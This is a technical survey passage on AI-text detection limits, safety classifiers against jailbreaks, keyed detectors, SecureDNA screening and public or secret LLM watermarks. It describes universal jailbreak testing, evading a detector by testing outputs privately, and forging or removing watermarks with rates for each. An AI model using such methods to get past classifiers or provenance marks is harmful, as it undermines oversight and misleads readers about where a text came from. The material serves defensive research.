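Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as language models get better at imitating people, and Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, agrees that nothing stops the two distributions from approaching each other. But the evidence from Sadasivan and colleagues is thin. They trained small networks on artificial sequences of three symbols, and compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, after reducing its vocabulary to five symbols. TV fell with model size in both experiments. Neither experiment shows how close a current model comes to human writing, and the developers of current models may not have trained them to imitate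 people closely.

### Longer texts and attackers who choose

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector can often use more than one text, since a social network account may have hundreds of posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. The number of posts needed for a given AUROC grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is measured between single posts.

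Suppose a feature appears in 70% of machine texts and 30% of human texts, and the texts don't otherwise differ. TV is 0.4 for a single text. With 25 independent texts from one account, a detector can flag the account if at least 13 have the feature. It misclassifies about 1.75% of accounts of either kind, so TV rises to 0.965 and the AUROC bound to 0.999. If the feature appears in 55% and 45% of texts instead, TV is 0.1 for a single text and the detector needs about 440 texts to do as well.

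A longer text can help in the same way, though its sentences are not independent. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) cites a result that around 500 words should be enough even when TV is very small. But no single length is enough for every TV, because the required length grows without limit as TV approaches zero.

Mixing human and machine writing also makes detection harder. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) analyses texts in which a share α of the machine text is human-like. The exponent in its error bound is multiplied by (1 − α)², so when α is one half, the detector needs about four times as much text for the same bound.

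These calculations treat the machine's texts as random samples, but an attacker who has the detector can choose which texts to publish. If the detector catches 99% of a model's texts, the attacker can generate texts and test them privately until one passes, which takes about 100 attempts on average. The published texts then follow a different distribution from the model's usual output, and this detector catches none of them. Collecting more posts from the account won't help if every post has passed the same test. Another detector might still pick up a difference, but only if the attacker hasn't tested the posts against it too.

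The bound is less of a problem for an AI developer who adds a watermark to make the model's output differ from human text.

### Classifiers of dangerous output

AI developers also use classifiers to stop their models from helping people build weapons or attack computers. Ball and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter on prompts or outputs can reliably separate harmful from harmless cases for every possible language model. They acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways, so tests provide the best evidence about existing systems.

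*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Testers looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer most forbidden questions in some field. Such a method resembles a stored change that works on many inputs. The tests used eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if an automated grader rated more than five of the answers at least half as complete as those of a model without safeguards.

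| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

In the final system, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got the guarded model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, while an earlier system had a refusal rate of 0.38%.

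This is good evidence that finding a jailbreak takes a lot of work, but the differences between the systems are less certain. With only two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand, which includes the older system's rate. The results also depend on the testers' skill. No participant in the testing programme found a method that got the two-stage system in the table to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

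Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 (2026) describes the classifiers that detect use of the model for cyberattacks as effective. When they detect such use, a weaker model takes over, so Fable 5 performs about as well as the weaker model in cyber evaluations. False alarms have been a problem for such classifiers. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that safety classifiers intervened in 5% of cases on the FrontierBench benchmark with a newer model, down from 42%, with little change in measured resistance to attack.

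Cunningham and colleagues' testers submitted queries to a running system, so the figures measure its resistance to black-box attacks, not how long it would last against someone with the weights. An attacker who has the guarded model itself can run it without the classifier. If only the classifier leaks, the attacker would still need the guarded model's activations to run the probes, and its answers to see whether an attack produces anything useful. But they could test prompts and sample answers against the separate classifier on their own computer, where Anthropic couldn't see them.

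## Detection with a secret key

An attacker who has a copy of a classifier or perceptual hash can test inputs in private until one works. An operator can prevent this by making the detector's answers depend on a secret key k that never leaves the operator's machines. The attacker may know the design and even the list of flagged items, but has to submit an input to learn how the detector treats it. If D_k is the detector with key k, an attacker A succeeds with probability

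Pr[ k drawn at random; x* ← A^(D_k) : A has not submitted x*, and D_k(x*) is wrong ].

The superscript means that A can submit inputs to D_k and see the outputs. A public key drawn at random already makes stored answers nearly useless. A secret key also stops the attacker from searching in private after the key is drawn.

Suppose a list holds a million 64-bit hash values. If the function is public, an attacker finds a false match after hashing about 18 trillion random files, which takes about five hours at a billion hashes per second. If the values come from a good secret-key function, the attacker can test a file only by submitting it, and the operator can count submissions. A billion submissions would have about a one in 18,000 chance of producing a false match.

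### A membership test that withstands queries

*Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) studies this game for the *Bloom filter*, a compact way to store a list. A Bloom filter accepts every item on the list, but also a small share ε of other items. For a million items and an ε of one in a thousand, it needs at least about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, however long the items are.

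One of their examples is a mail server that keeps its trusted senders in such a filter and marks all other mail as spam. A spammer who knows the hash function and the trusted addresses can rebuild the filter and test new addresses without querying the server. About one in a thousand will pass, so a million tries yield about a thousand usable addresses. The usual analysis doesn't cover this attack because it applies only to addresses chosen independently of the hash function.

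In Naor and Yogev's game, the attacker chooses the list, submits queries one at a time, and then names a new item that the filter should reject. The filter is secure if it wrongly accepts this item with probability at most about ε, whatever the attacker has learned from the queries.

Any Bloom filter meets this definition if it first scrambles each item with a secret *pseudorandom permutation*, a keyed function, such as the AES cipher, that nobody without the key can distinguish from a random permutation. The attacker can't predict the scrambled value of a new item, so earlier answers don't help in choosing the next one. This is an explicit reduction, because an attacker who did noticeably better than ε could be used to tell the cipher from a random permutation. The filter needs extra memory only for the key, perhaps 128 bits, and Naor and Yogev report that their version with AES is essentially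 as fast as an insecure filter.

The guarantee doesn't cover errors that the attacker finds by submitting inputs. With an ε of one in a thousand, a spammer who opens a thousand accounts will find about one that passes. An operator whose false matches could lead to a police report needs a much smaller ε, and therefore longer stored values.

Keeping an ordinary hash function secret is not always enough, because the filter's answers reveal information about it. An attacker can submit many random items and then look for filter contents that would produce the same answers. A filter with m bits of memory can have at most 2^m different contents, so after enough answers, any contents that still fit will behave almost like the real ones. The attacker can then search this copy without querying the real filter. Naor and Yogev prove that if one-way functions did not exist, this attack would be efficient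 against every filter that saves a worthwhile amount of memory. With a pseudorandom permutation, the answers may still determine the key, but nobody can feasibly compute it from them. A filter can also withstand attackers with unlimited computing power, but its memory must grow with the number of queries it must withstand.

### What a key cannot repair

The permutation protects the filter because it acts on the whole item, before the filter discards any information. An operator who already has a list of image hashes might prefer to add the key afterwards. If p is the public perceptual hash and F_k is a secret-key function, the list would then hold F_k(p(x)) for each picture x. But if p(x) = p(x′), then

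F_k(p(x)) = F_k(p(x′)) for every key k.

Every collision in p is therefore also a collision in the new function. The attacker can build a collision in private, as researchers have done for PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, and plant one of the two pictures on the list as before. The outer key doesn't prevent evasion either, because the attacker can still test edits with p alone.

The outer key hides the list, so a thief who has the keyed values but not the key can't test whether a particular picture is on the list or reconstruct the rough shapes of a listed picture.

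The same rule applies to exact hashes. Applying a secret key to the SHA-1 values on an old list leaves all SHA-1 collisions in place, because files with the same SHA-1 value still get the same keyed value. If the operator still has the original files, they can run a secret-key function over each complete file. Two files prepared in advance to collide under SHA-1 will almost certainly get different values.

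An outer key also removes the tolerance for small differences, since F_k turns nearby hash values into unrelated ones. To accept up to ten differing bits in a 256-bit hash, the operator would have to store about 290 quadrillion keyed values per picture. Boyle and colleagues suggest instead encrypting the hash values and letting a server decrypt them for each comparison.

The key could also go inside the perceptual hash, for instance as a secret choice of features. Similar pictures must still get similar values, so answers to an attacker's queries can reveal something about those features. Hardt and Woodruff's attack on linear hashes works this way and doesn't require knowing the function.

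### Screening orders for DNA

SecureDNA is a keyed fingerprint system for dangerous sequences. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a free service that checks each request sent to a DNA synthesis company or machine against a list of hazards.

The system's software cuts an order into overlapping windows, each 30 or 42 DNA letters or 20 amino acids long, and looks for exact matches in a list of hazards. To catch altered versions of a hazard, the designers add predicted variants to the list beforehand. They also remove windows that occur in harmless genes. The keyed function only has to test whether two windows are equal, so the system doesn't need a perceptual hash, and there is no public inner hash whose collisions could cause false matches.

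An unkeyed hash would not hide 30-letter windows of DNA. There are 4^30 possible windows, or about 1.15 × 10^18, and a thousand machines each computing a billion hashes per second could try them all in 13 days. Anyone with the hashed list could recover its entries this way, and the service could read its customers' orders. A key shared by the DNA maker and the service wouldn't help, since either could still try every window.

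SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a third party, the keyserver, which helps compute the hashes without seeing the windows. A common way to do this is to turn the window into an element M of a mathematical group in which logarithms are hard to compute. The DNA maker picks a random number β and sends M^β. The keyserver returns M^(βk), and the DNA maker removes β to get M^k. The keyserver sees only a random-looking element, and the DNA maker never learns k.

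A dishonest keyserver could still hash every possible window to read both the orders and the list. Baum and colleagues therefore split the key among several servers. In their example with five servers, any three can compute a hash together, while two learn nothing about the key. The servers regularly replace their shares, so a thief has to break into three of them between one replacement and the next.

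The key keeps customers' orders, which may be trade secrets, confidential. It also hides the list, which may include newly discovered hazards, and the choice of variants, which would help someone trying to evade the screening. But the key doesn't make the list more complete or force DNA makers to use the service. Baum and colleagues expect that tools for designing new proteins will gradually make the list less effective.

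The list's secrecy also depends on limiting queries, because a customer with unlimited access could test one window after another. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), Sherman, Romano and colleagues found a way around the limits without breaking the cryptography. The servers did not properly verify who was contacting them, so a malicious server could pose as an honest DNA maker that had connected to it and use up that maker's query allowance. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixes this. The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that it also monitors for unusual behaviour and considers the list's secrecy less important, since most of the hazards are already public.

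### A text watermark with a secret key

A watermark avoids the statistical limit on detectors of AI-generated text by adding a difference that is easy to measure with the key. The *Gumbel-max* method, which computer scientist Scott Aaronson presented in 2022, adds this difference by replacing the random choices a language model makes as it writes.

A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each candidate v a probability p(v). The watermarking program uses the secret key, the last few tokens and v to compute a number r(v) that looks uniformly random between 0 and 1. It then chooses the candidate with the largest r(v)^(1/p(v)). Suppose "big" has probability 0.7 and r = 0.5, while "large" has probability 0.3 and r = 0.9. The result is 0.37 for "big" and 0.70 for "large", so the program writes "large". Averaged over all keys, it still chooses "big" 70% of the time.

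The chosen tokens tend to have high values of r. The detector recomputes r for each token in a text and adds up the scores

S = Σ −ln(1 − r).

In a text written without the key, each token's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the total for 400 tokens has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of √400 = 20. A total of 480 is 4 standard deviations above the mean, and an unmarked text reaches it with a probability of about 8 in 100,000. If a watermarked model chose between two equally likely tokens at every step, the average score would be 1.5 per token and the total about 600. Where the model is certain of the next token, it picks that token whatever its r is, so the score gives no evidence of the watermark.

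The operator can set the false-alarm rate without knowing anything about how people write. For 400 tokens, a threshold of about 465 gives one false alarm in a thousand unmarked texts, and about 502 gives one in a million. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, point out that this control depends on the key staying secret. The calculation assumes that the author chose the words without regard to r. Someone with the key can choose words with high values to make a human text look machine-written.

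### What the detector's answers give away

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much an attacker gains from access to a watermark detector. They compared four levels of access:

- no access;
- a yes-or-no answer;
- the *p-value*, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high;
- the score of every token.

They call the last level white-box access, although the attacker sees scores and not necessarily the key.

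The main tests used texts by Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions and human answers. The researchers repeated the main attacks with Gemma-3-4B and SmolLM2-1.7B. For forgery, they started from 1,000 human answers averaging 220 tokens and tried to make the detector flag them. For removal, they started from marked texts averaging 360 tokens. They set the detector's false-positive rate to one in a thousand. The table shows how often attacks on single-key Gumbel-max succeeded.

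| Attack | No access | Yes-or-no answer | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery by changing up to 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Removal by changing up to 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |

The yes-or-no answer hardly helped with forgery by word edits, since the difference between 0.2% and 0.3% is one text in a thousand. The answer stays "no" until the text crosses the threshold, so the attacker can't tell which edits are bringing it closer. Token scores provide that information. A p-value is nearly as useful, because the attacker can estimate a token's score by submitting the text with and without that token, though this takes more queries.

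An attacker without any access can remove the mark by rephrasing the whole text with another language model, which defeated the detector in 70.4% of cases. The secret key therefore protects human authors from forgery much better than it protects readers from unmarked machine text.

### Publishing half of the watermark

If only the provider can run the detector, nobody else can check a text. Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the generator chooses one of two keys at random for each token, with equal probability. The provider releases a detector for the first key and withholds the second. Anyone can then check half of the signal, while the provider's detector uses the average of both scores.

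The released detector is weaker because it uses only half the signal. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, it missed 9.0% of unaltered marked texts, whereas the provider's detector missed 1.7%.

An attacker guided by the released detector changes the first score more than the second. The provider can test for this by calculating

T = S_released − S_withheld.

In an untampered text, each token was equally likely to come from either key, so swapping its two scores would give an equally likely result. The test swaps scores at random positions, repeats this 50,000 times, and counts how often the difference is at least as extreme as the real one. It reports a forgery if the released score is suspiciously high in a text that the provider's detector flags, and a removal if the score is suspiciously low in a text that the detector does not flag. An unmarked text can trigger a false alarm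 in either the watermark test or the removal test, which raises the overall false alarm rate for such texts to about two in a thousand.

The next table gives results for this design when the attacker sees the released detector's token scores. The last column counts forgeries that the provider's detector flags as machine text but the tampering test misses.

| Forgery by word edits | Fools released detector | Fools provider's detector | Also passes tampering test |
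|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% of words | 56.3% | 22.8% | 18.4% |
| Up to 20% of words | 99.3% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| Up to 40% of words | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Up to 20%, allowing for the tampering test | 99.9% | 69.8% | 44.7% |

The test works well against attackers who push the released score as high as they can. The attacker in the last row knew about the test and stopped earlier, and 44.7% of those forgeries went undetected. Milis and colleagues describe the risk as bounded, but that rate is far too high if a flagged text can get a student expelled. A provider that releases only yes-or-no answers avoids most of this risk, because forgery then succeeds about as rarely as it does with no access.

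The test also misses any change that affects both scores equally. Rephrasing the text without using a detector has this effect, and about 81% of such removals passed both tests. Changing a few words in a genuine marked text, for example to insert someone's name into a defamatory sentence, has the same effect. The text keeps most of its watermark, so the provider appears responsible for the altered version.

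Some attackers don't need a detector, because they can collect a model's marked texts and estimate which tokens the watermark favours after a given context. When r depended on the previous two tokens, this method forged most texts without creating an imbalance between the keys. When r depended on the previous three, as in the main experiments, the method succeeded in at most 3% of cases. A longer context makes the watermark harder to learn but easier to remove, because each edit changes r for more of the tokens that follow.

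### What secrecy costs

A secret-key detector requires everyone else to trust the provider that holds the key. A wrongly accused author can't recompute the score, and publishing the key to settle the dispute would make forgery easy. The provider could also forge a marked text itself. Some detectors also need more than the key. *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a watermark that can carry a message, such as a user's identity, and ignores tokens that the model found too predictable. Kim, Kim and Kim note that a detector therefore needs the model or an equivalent one to recompute how predictable each token was, so the method suits checks by the provider.

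Users may also object to being traceable. Han and Hashimoto report that a large deployment by Anthropic drew accusations of surveillance and concentration of power, and that users rephrase texts to escape detection. Their alternative estimates how common machine text is in a collection without identifying individual texts, so a school can't use it to check an essay. A keyed hash labels each complete answer green or red, and the generator sometimes discards a red answer and writes another. In their example with the privacy parameter ε set to 1 (a different ε from the Bloom filter's), the generator keeps a red answer with probability e^(−1), about 37%. If half of all possible answers are green, the share of green among marked texts rises to 73%. One green text is weak evidence of marking, but if 615 out of 1,000 texts are green, about half of the collection is probably marked, with a standard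 error of about 7 percentage points.

Queries can leak information even when the operator shows no answers. Naor and Yogev give the example of a web server that looks for a page on its slow disk only if a Bloom filter indicates that the page is there. A visitor can infer the filter's answer from the delay. Good keyed functions keep such answers from revealing the key, but if a watermark detector publishes detailed scores, a forger can use them to fake the watermark without learning the key. Operators can return only yes or no. They can also limit the number of queries if they know who is asking, but SecureDNA's servers did not identify who sent each query.

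An attacker who steals the key regains every advantage of knowing the function, including unlimited private tests. Secret keys are therefore a poor choice for detectors that run on users' devices, such as an approval list for programs. After a theft, the operator of a fingerprint list can draw a new key and hash the original files again, if they still have them. A provider can switch to a new watermark key for future texts, but texts already in circulation keep the old mark. Because the thief can add that mark to any text, it no longer proves where a text came from unless someone can show that the text existed before the theft.

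Splitting the key among several servers, as SecureDNA does, makes it harder to steal, but outsiders still have to ask the key holders for every check. Giving outsiders a complete copy of the detector would also give them the key, because these watermarks, unlike digital signatures, use the same key to make and check the mark.

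## Signed watermarks that anyone can check

A provider can build a watermark that works like a digital signature, marking text with a secret key and publishing a verification key and the whole detector. Anyone can then check a text without asking the provider, and a wrongly accused author can repeat the check. An attacker can also run the detector in private as often as they like, but this doesn't reveal the secret key.

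The marking program has to hide the provider's signature in the words of each answer, because a signature attached to the file is lost when someone copies only the words.

### Soundness and unforgeability

A watermark is *sound* if its detector almost never flags text that someone wrote independently of the keys. The false-alarm calculation for Gumbel-max is a guarantee of this kind. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) points out that this guarantee doesn't cover anyone who has seen marked text, because marked text depends on the keys. It therefore doesn't cover a forger who studies a model's answers or its verification key, or an honest user who asks for a draft and then rewrites most of it.

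Lin and colleagues define a stronger property, *unforgeability*. The attacker receives the verification key vk, requests as many marked answers as they like, and then produces a text z. Let Φ(z, y) = 1 mean that z is close to the answer y or to part of it. The watermark is robust and unforgeable if, for every efficient attacker and with all but negligible probability,

Verify(vk, z) = 1 if and only if Φ(z, y) = 1 for some answer y that the attacker received.

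The "if" rules out evasion by small edits, and the "only if" rules out forgery. Unlike the correct label for a classifier, the correct result here is easy to compute because it depends only on Φ and the answers the attacker received. Anyone who has those answers can therefore confirm a claimed forgery.

As with hash collisions, texts that wrongly pass the check still exist, but the definition requires that efficient attackers can't find them.

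### Hiding an ordinary signature

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues hide a standard signature in generated text by *rejection sampling* in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023). The model writes an opening passage, and the program signs it. The model then writes a group of ℓ tokens, which the program hashes to one bit. If this bit matches the next bit of the signature, the program keeps the group. Otherwise the model writes another one, so each bit takes two attempts on average. Anyone can hash the groups to read the signature and check it with the verification key.

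If the model has only one plausible continuation, every attempt gives the same bit. An error-correcting code lets the program leave some of these bits wrong. Fairoze and colleagues prove that the marks are unforgeable and that nobody without the public key can tell marked text from ordinary output. They also implemented the scheme and report that it behaves as the proofs predict.

The proofs require very unpredictable text. According to Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, each group of ℓ tokens must have at least λ bits of *min-entropy*, so no particular sequence has a probability above 2^−λ. If λ is 128 and each token contributes 2 bits, a group needs 64 tokens. The scheme guarantees detection when an unaltered stretch of 2ℓ(1 + s) tokens survives, where s is the length of the signature in bits. For a 512-bit signature, that is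 65,664 tokens, about the length of a short novel. Smaller groups would reduce this length, but the proof would no longer apply. Bai (2025), in *Let Watermarks Speak*, considers the min-entropy assumption unrealistic for current models.

The signature is also valid only for the exact passage that the program signed. If an attacker changes one word, the passage's hash changes and the signature no longer matches. The error-correcting code doesn't help, because it protects the hidden signature and not the signed passage. An attacker can therefore remove the watermark by changing one word in every signed passage, which leaves the text nearly identical.

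### A signature that tolerates edits

Lin and colleagues solve this with a property-preserving hash h, whose values show whether two texts are close. To sign a passage y, the program computes h(y) and signs that value with an ordinary signature τ. The *robust signature* is the pair (h(y), τ). It has to include h(y) because a reader who has only an edited copy of y can't compute that value.

To check a text z against the pair, the detector verifies that τ is a valid signature of h(y), then uses h(y) and h(z) to test whether y and z are close. A small edit changes h(z) but not h(y) or its signature, so both tests still succeed.

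Suppose a forger produces a pair that passes with a text z, although z is far from every passage the provider signed with that pair. If the pair is new, the forger has broken the ordinary signature scheme. If the forger copied the pair from a genuine passage y, then y and z wrongly count as close under h, so the forger has broken the hash. This explicit reduction holds even if the attacker knows the whole detector.

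Lin and colleagues show that a simpler hash is enough, because the detector has z itself, not just its hash. The signer signs an ordinary hash g(y) together with some error-correcting information about y. The detector uses the error-correcting information to find passages close to z that could be the original, and accepts one if its hash equals g(y). If z is far from y, any passage the detector accepts differs from y but has the same hash. If g is SHA-256, a forger must therefore either forge an ordinary signature or find a SHA-256 collision.

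### Linking the passages

The marking program divides an answer into passages of equal length and hides the robust signature of each passage in the next one. The detector reads a signature from each passage and checks it against the previous passage. It tries every starting position, so it can find a copied section in the middle of a longer document.

The last passage is a weak point, because no later passage carries its signature. Hiding bits in text requires no secret in the public version of the scheme, so an attacker can copy a genuine passage and follow it with one of their own, worded to carry the genuine passage's signature. The detector accepts the two together, although the provider's model wrote only the first.

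The theorem doesn't cover the last passage, so this doesn't contradict it. If the detector requires ten linked passages, the first nine must be close to nine consecutive passages of a single answer. The detector can therefore safely attribute only those nine to the provider.

### Recovering the original

If someone changes the meaning of a marked text by altering a few words, a tolerant detector still attributes the text to the provider. Lin and colleagues therefore add *recoverability*, which lets the detector also reconstruct the original passage, so a reader can see which words changed.

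The method exploits the leak in property-preserving hashes for exact Hamming distance, which lets anyone with h(y) and a text at exactly the maximum permitted distance t from y recover y. Lin and colleagues show how to find such a text from any close copy z of n bits. They flip the bits of z in order, keeping each change and testing the result. Each flip changes the distance from y by one. If t is less than n/2, flipping all the bits leaves the text too far from y, so the test must change from "close" to "far" at some point. The text just before that change is at distance t.

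Recovery needs neither the model nor the original prompt. In the unforgeable version, every recovered passage must be part of an answer the attacker received, so nobody can make the detector produce a fake original. A teacher could use recovery to see what a model wrote and how a student changed it. But recovery can also reduce privacy. If a user replaces a friend's name in a marked letter before publishing it, readers may be able to recover the name.

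Recovery also doesn't show what the user asked. In Bai's example, someone presents a model's advice on searing a steak as its answer to a question about a dead pet. The answer is genuine and unaltered, so it passes Lin and colleagues' test. Bai hides a hash of the prompt in the answer so that a detector can compare the hash with the claimed prompt. But only people who hold a secret key can use that detector.

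### What the proofs require

Lin and colleagues prove theorems about their scheme but report no implementation. They measure closeness by Hamming distance, so the proofs cover only substitutions. Inserting one word shifts everything after it within the passage, and the shifted text may differ from the original in about half its bits. The detector can realign in later passages, but it needs two consecutive passages without such a shift. Lin and colleagues expect that signatures robust to insertions and deletions are achievable.

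The public version hides its signatures with Fairoze and colleagues' method, and its proof models the hash function as a random oracle. The first group of tokens in each passage must remain intact, and the version tolerates a smaller share of substitutions as groups and passages get longer.

The signed watermark also needs a lot of text. Suppose a passage must carry a 256-bit hash value and a 512-bit signature, and an error-correcting code doubles the total from 768 bits to 1,536. With 16 tokens per bit and an opening group of 16 tokens, the passage has 24,592 tokens. The detector needs two such passages, or 49,184 tokens, not counting the information that makes the signature tolerant of edits.

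A version with a secret detection key tolerates substitutions in a fixed share of positions, below one quarter. It hides the signature with a *pseudorandom code*, an error-correcting code whose output looks random to anyone without the key. If the key leaks, attackers may learn to remove marks, but they still can't forge them, as they could with a leaked Gumbel-max key.

The entropy condition Lin and colleagues state for this version can't be right, because it requires more than 2n bits of min-entropy from an n-bit text, which can have at most n. The construction itself implies a rough requirement. If the less likely value of the next bit has probability q, the program hides the wrong bit with probability 1/2 − q. The average error rate must stay below a quarter, so q must average more than a quarter, which requires over half a bit of entropy per bit of text. For tokens written as 17 bits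 each, that is more than 8.5 bits per token, while an even choice between two tokens provides only one bit.

### Signed images

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scheme for pictures. The program computes an *embedding*, a short list of numbers meant to be similar for pictures that look alike. It signs the embedding and hides it in the picture along with the signature. The detector checks the signature and compares the hidden embedding with the embedding of the picture it is checking.

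A forger must again either break the signature scheme or find two different-looking pictures with similar embeddings. Such pictures are easy to find for the embeddings that Fairoze, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested, including trained neural networks, so the proof is correct but offers no protection in practice. A proof that relied on collisions in PhotoDNA or NeuralHash being hard to find would have the same problem.

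Replacing the embedding with a property-preserving hash would rule out this attack, but Hamming distance between pixel values poorly measures how similar pictures look. Lin and colleagues mention a hash for Euclidean distance that relies on a recent assumption, but warn that it may be impractical for ordinary pixel values.

### Statistical evidence for a signed record

Hiding a whole signature takes a lot of text, and too many errors make the signature unreadable. *DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the signature outside the text. The provider signs a short record containing a message (32 bits by default) and publishes it in a registry. The marking program expands the message into many one-bit equations. Every possible next token counts as a vote on one equation, and the program favours tokens whose votes agree with the message. A checker adds up the votes in a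 text and compares the result with the signed records.

The detector can tolerate many wrong votes because it doesn't need to read any message exactly. In tests with 30 prompts per setting, Fu and colleagues detected between 96.7% and 100% of marked texts after each of eight kinds of editing or reuse, including truncation, substitution and copying into another document. The detector rejected every unmarked text and every text checked in the wrong context. But these samples are small, and with no false alarms among 30 texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%.

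Fu and colleagues offer a much weaker guarantee against forgery than Lin and colleagues do. They claim only that an attacker can't create evidence for a record the provider never signed, apart from chance matches. If anyone can compute how a token votes, an attacker can pick an existing record and write new text that supports it. The signature protects the record from forgery but doesn't prove the provider's model wrote the text.

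Some other public detectors use no signature. Milis and colleagues describe a 2024 design that uses one neural network to mark text and another to detect the mark, and they call it unforgeable even when the detector is public. But an attacker who has the detector can search for texts that it accepts, and no reduction shows that this search is hard.

Fu and colleagues also mention PVMark, which keeps the detector's key secret but uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the provider ran the detector correctly. This would help an author who disputes a result, but the provider would still have to run each check.

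### Keys that detect only some marks

Public detection helps people who want to remove a mark, because they can edit a text until the detector no longer finds it. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps detection private but lets the provider delegate part of it. A classifier assigns each output an attribute, such as its subject area, and the provider issues keys that work only for certain attributes. A conference could give each area chair a key for papers in that area. The chair could not use that key to distinguish marked papers in other areas from ordinary text.

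The scheme derives each mark's secret from the attribute, using a *constrained pseudorandom function*. Someone with a restricted key can compute this function for permitted attributes, but its value for any other attribute looks random to them. Huang and colleagues combine it with a pseudorandom code and prove that authorised detectors still find the mark after a limited share of substitutions. They also built a prototype.

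The proof assumes that an attacker can almost never change the attribute with a small edit. Ordinary classifiers don't meet that standard, so an attacker might defeat the watermark by fooling the classifier. The keys also don't separate marking from checking the way signatures do. A detector recomputes the secret behind the mark, so anyone who holds a key could probably forge marks for the attributes that key covers. The soundness guarantee applies to attackers whose keys are for other attributes.

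| Scheme | Who can detect marks | What the proof covers | Edits that the mark survives | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairoze and colleagues, text | anyone | forgery by attackers with the public key | any edits that leave a long enough stretch unaltered | yes |
| Fairoze, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, images | anyone | forgery, if the embedding resists collisions | changes that preserve the embedding and the hidden data | tests of embeddings, which failed |
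| Lin and colleagues, public version | anyone | forgery and removal by small edits | a very small share of substitutions, none in a passage's opening | none reported |
| Lin and colleagues, secret detection key | key holders | the same, with forgery protection even if the detection key leaks | substitutions in a fixed share of positions | none reported |
| Fu and colleagues | anyone | evidence for unsigned records | truncation, substitution and copying, in small tests | prototype |
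| Huang and colleagues | holders of a key for the attribute | detection outside a key's scope, and removal by small edits | a limited share of substitutions | prototype |

### Text without a mark

All these schemes need the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the marking program, and others can use a provider that doesn't mark its output. Even if the provider cooperates, users can remove the mark by rewriting the text. Unforgeability requires that this be possible, because the detector must reject any text that is far from all the answers the user received. If distance means Hamming distance, a thorough paraphrase is far from the original even when it says the same thing.

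A text without a valid mark may come from a person, an unmarked model, or a marked model whose answer somebody rewrote. The detector can't distinguish these cases, even when its verification key is public.
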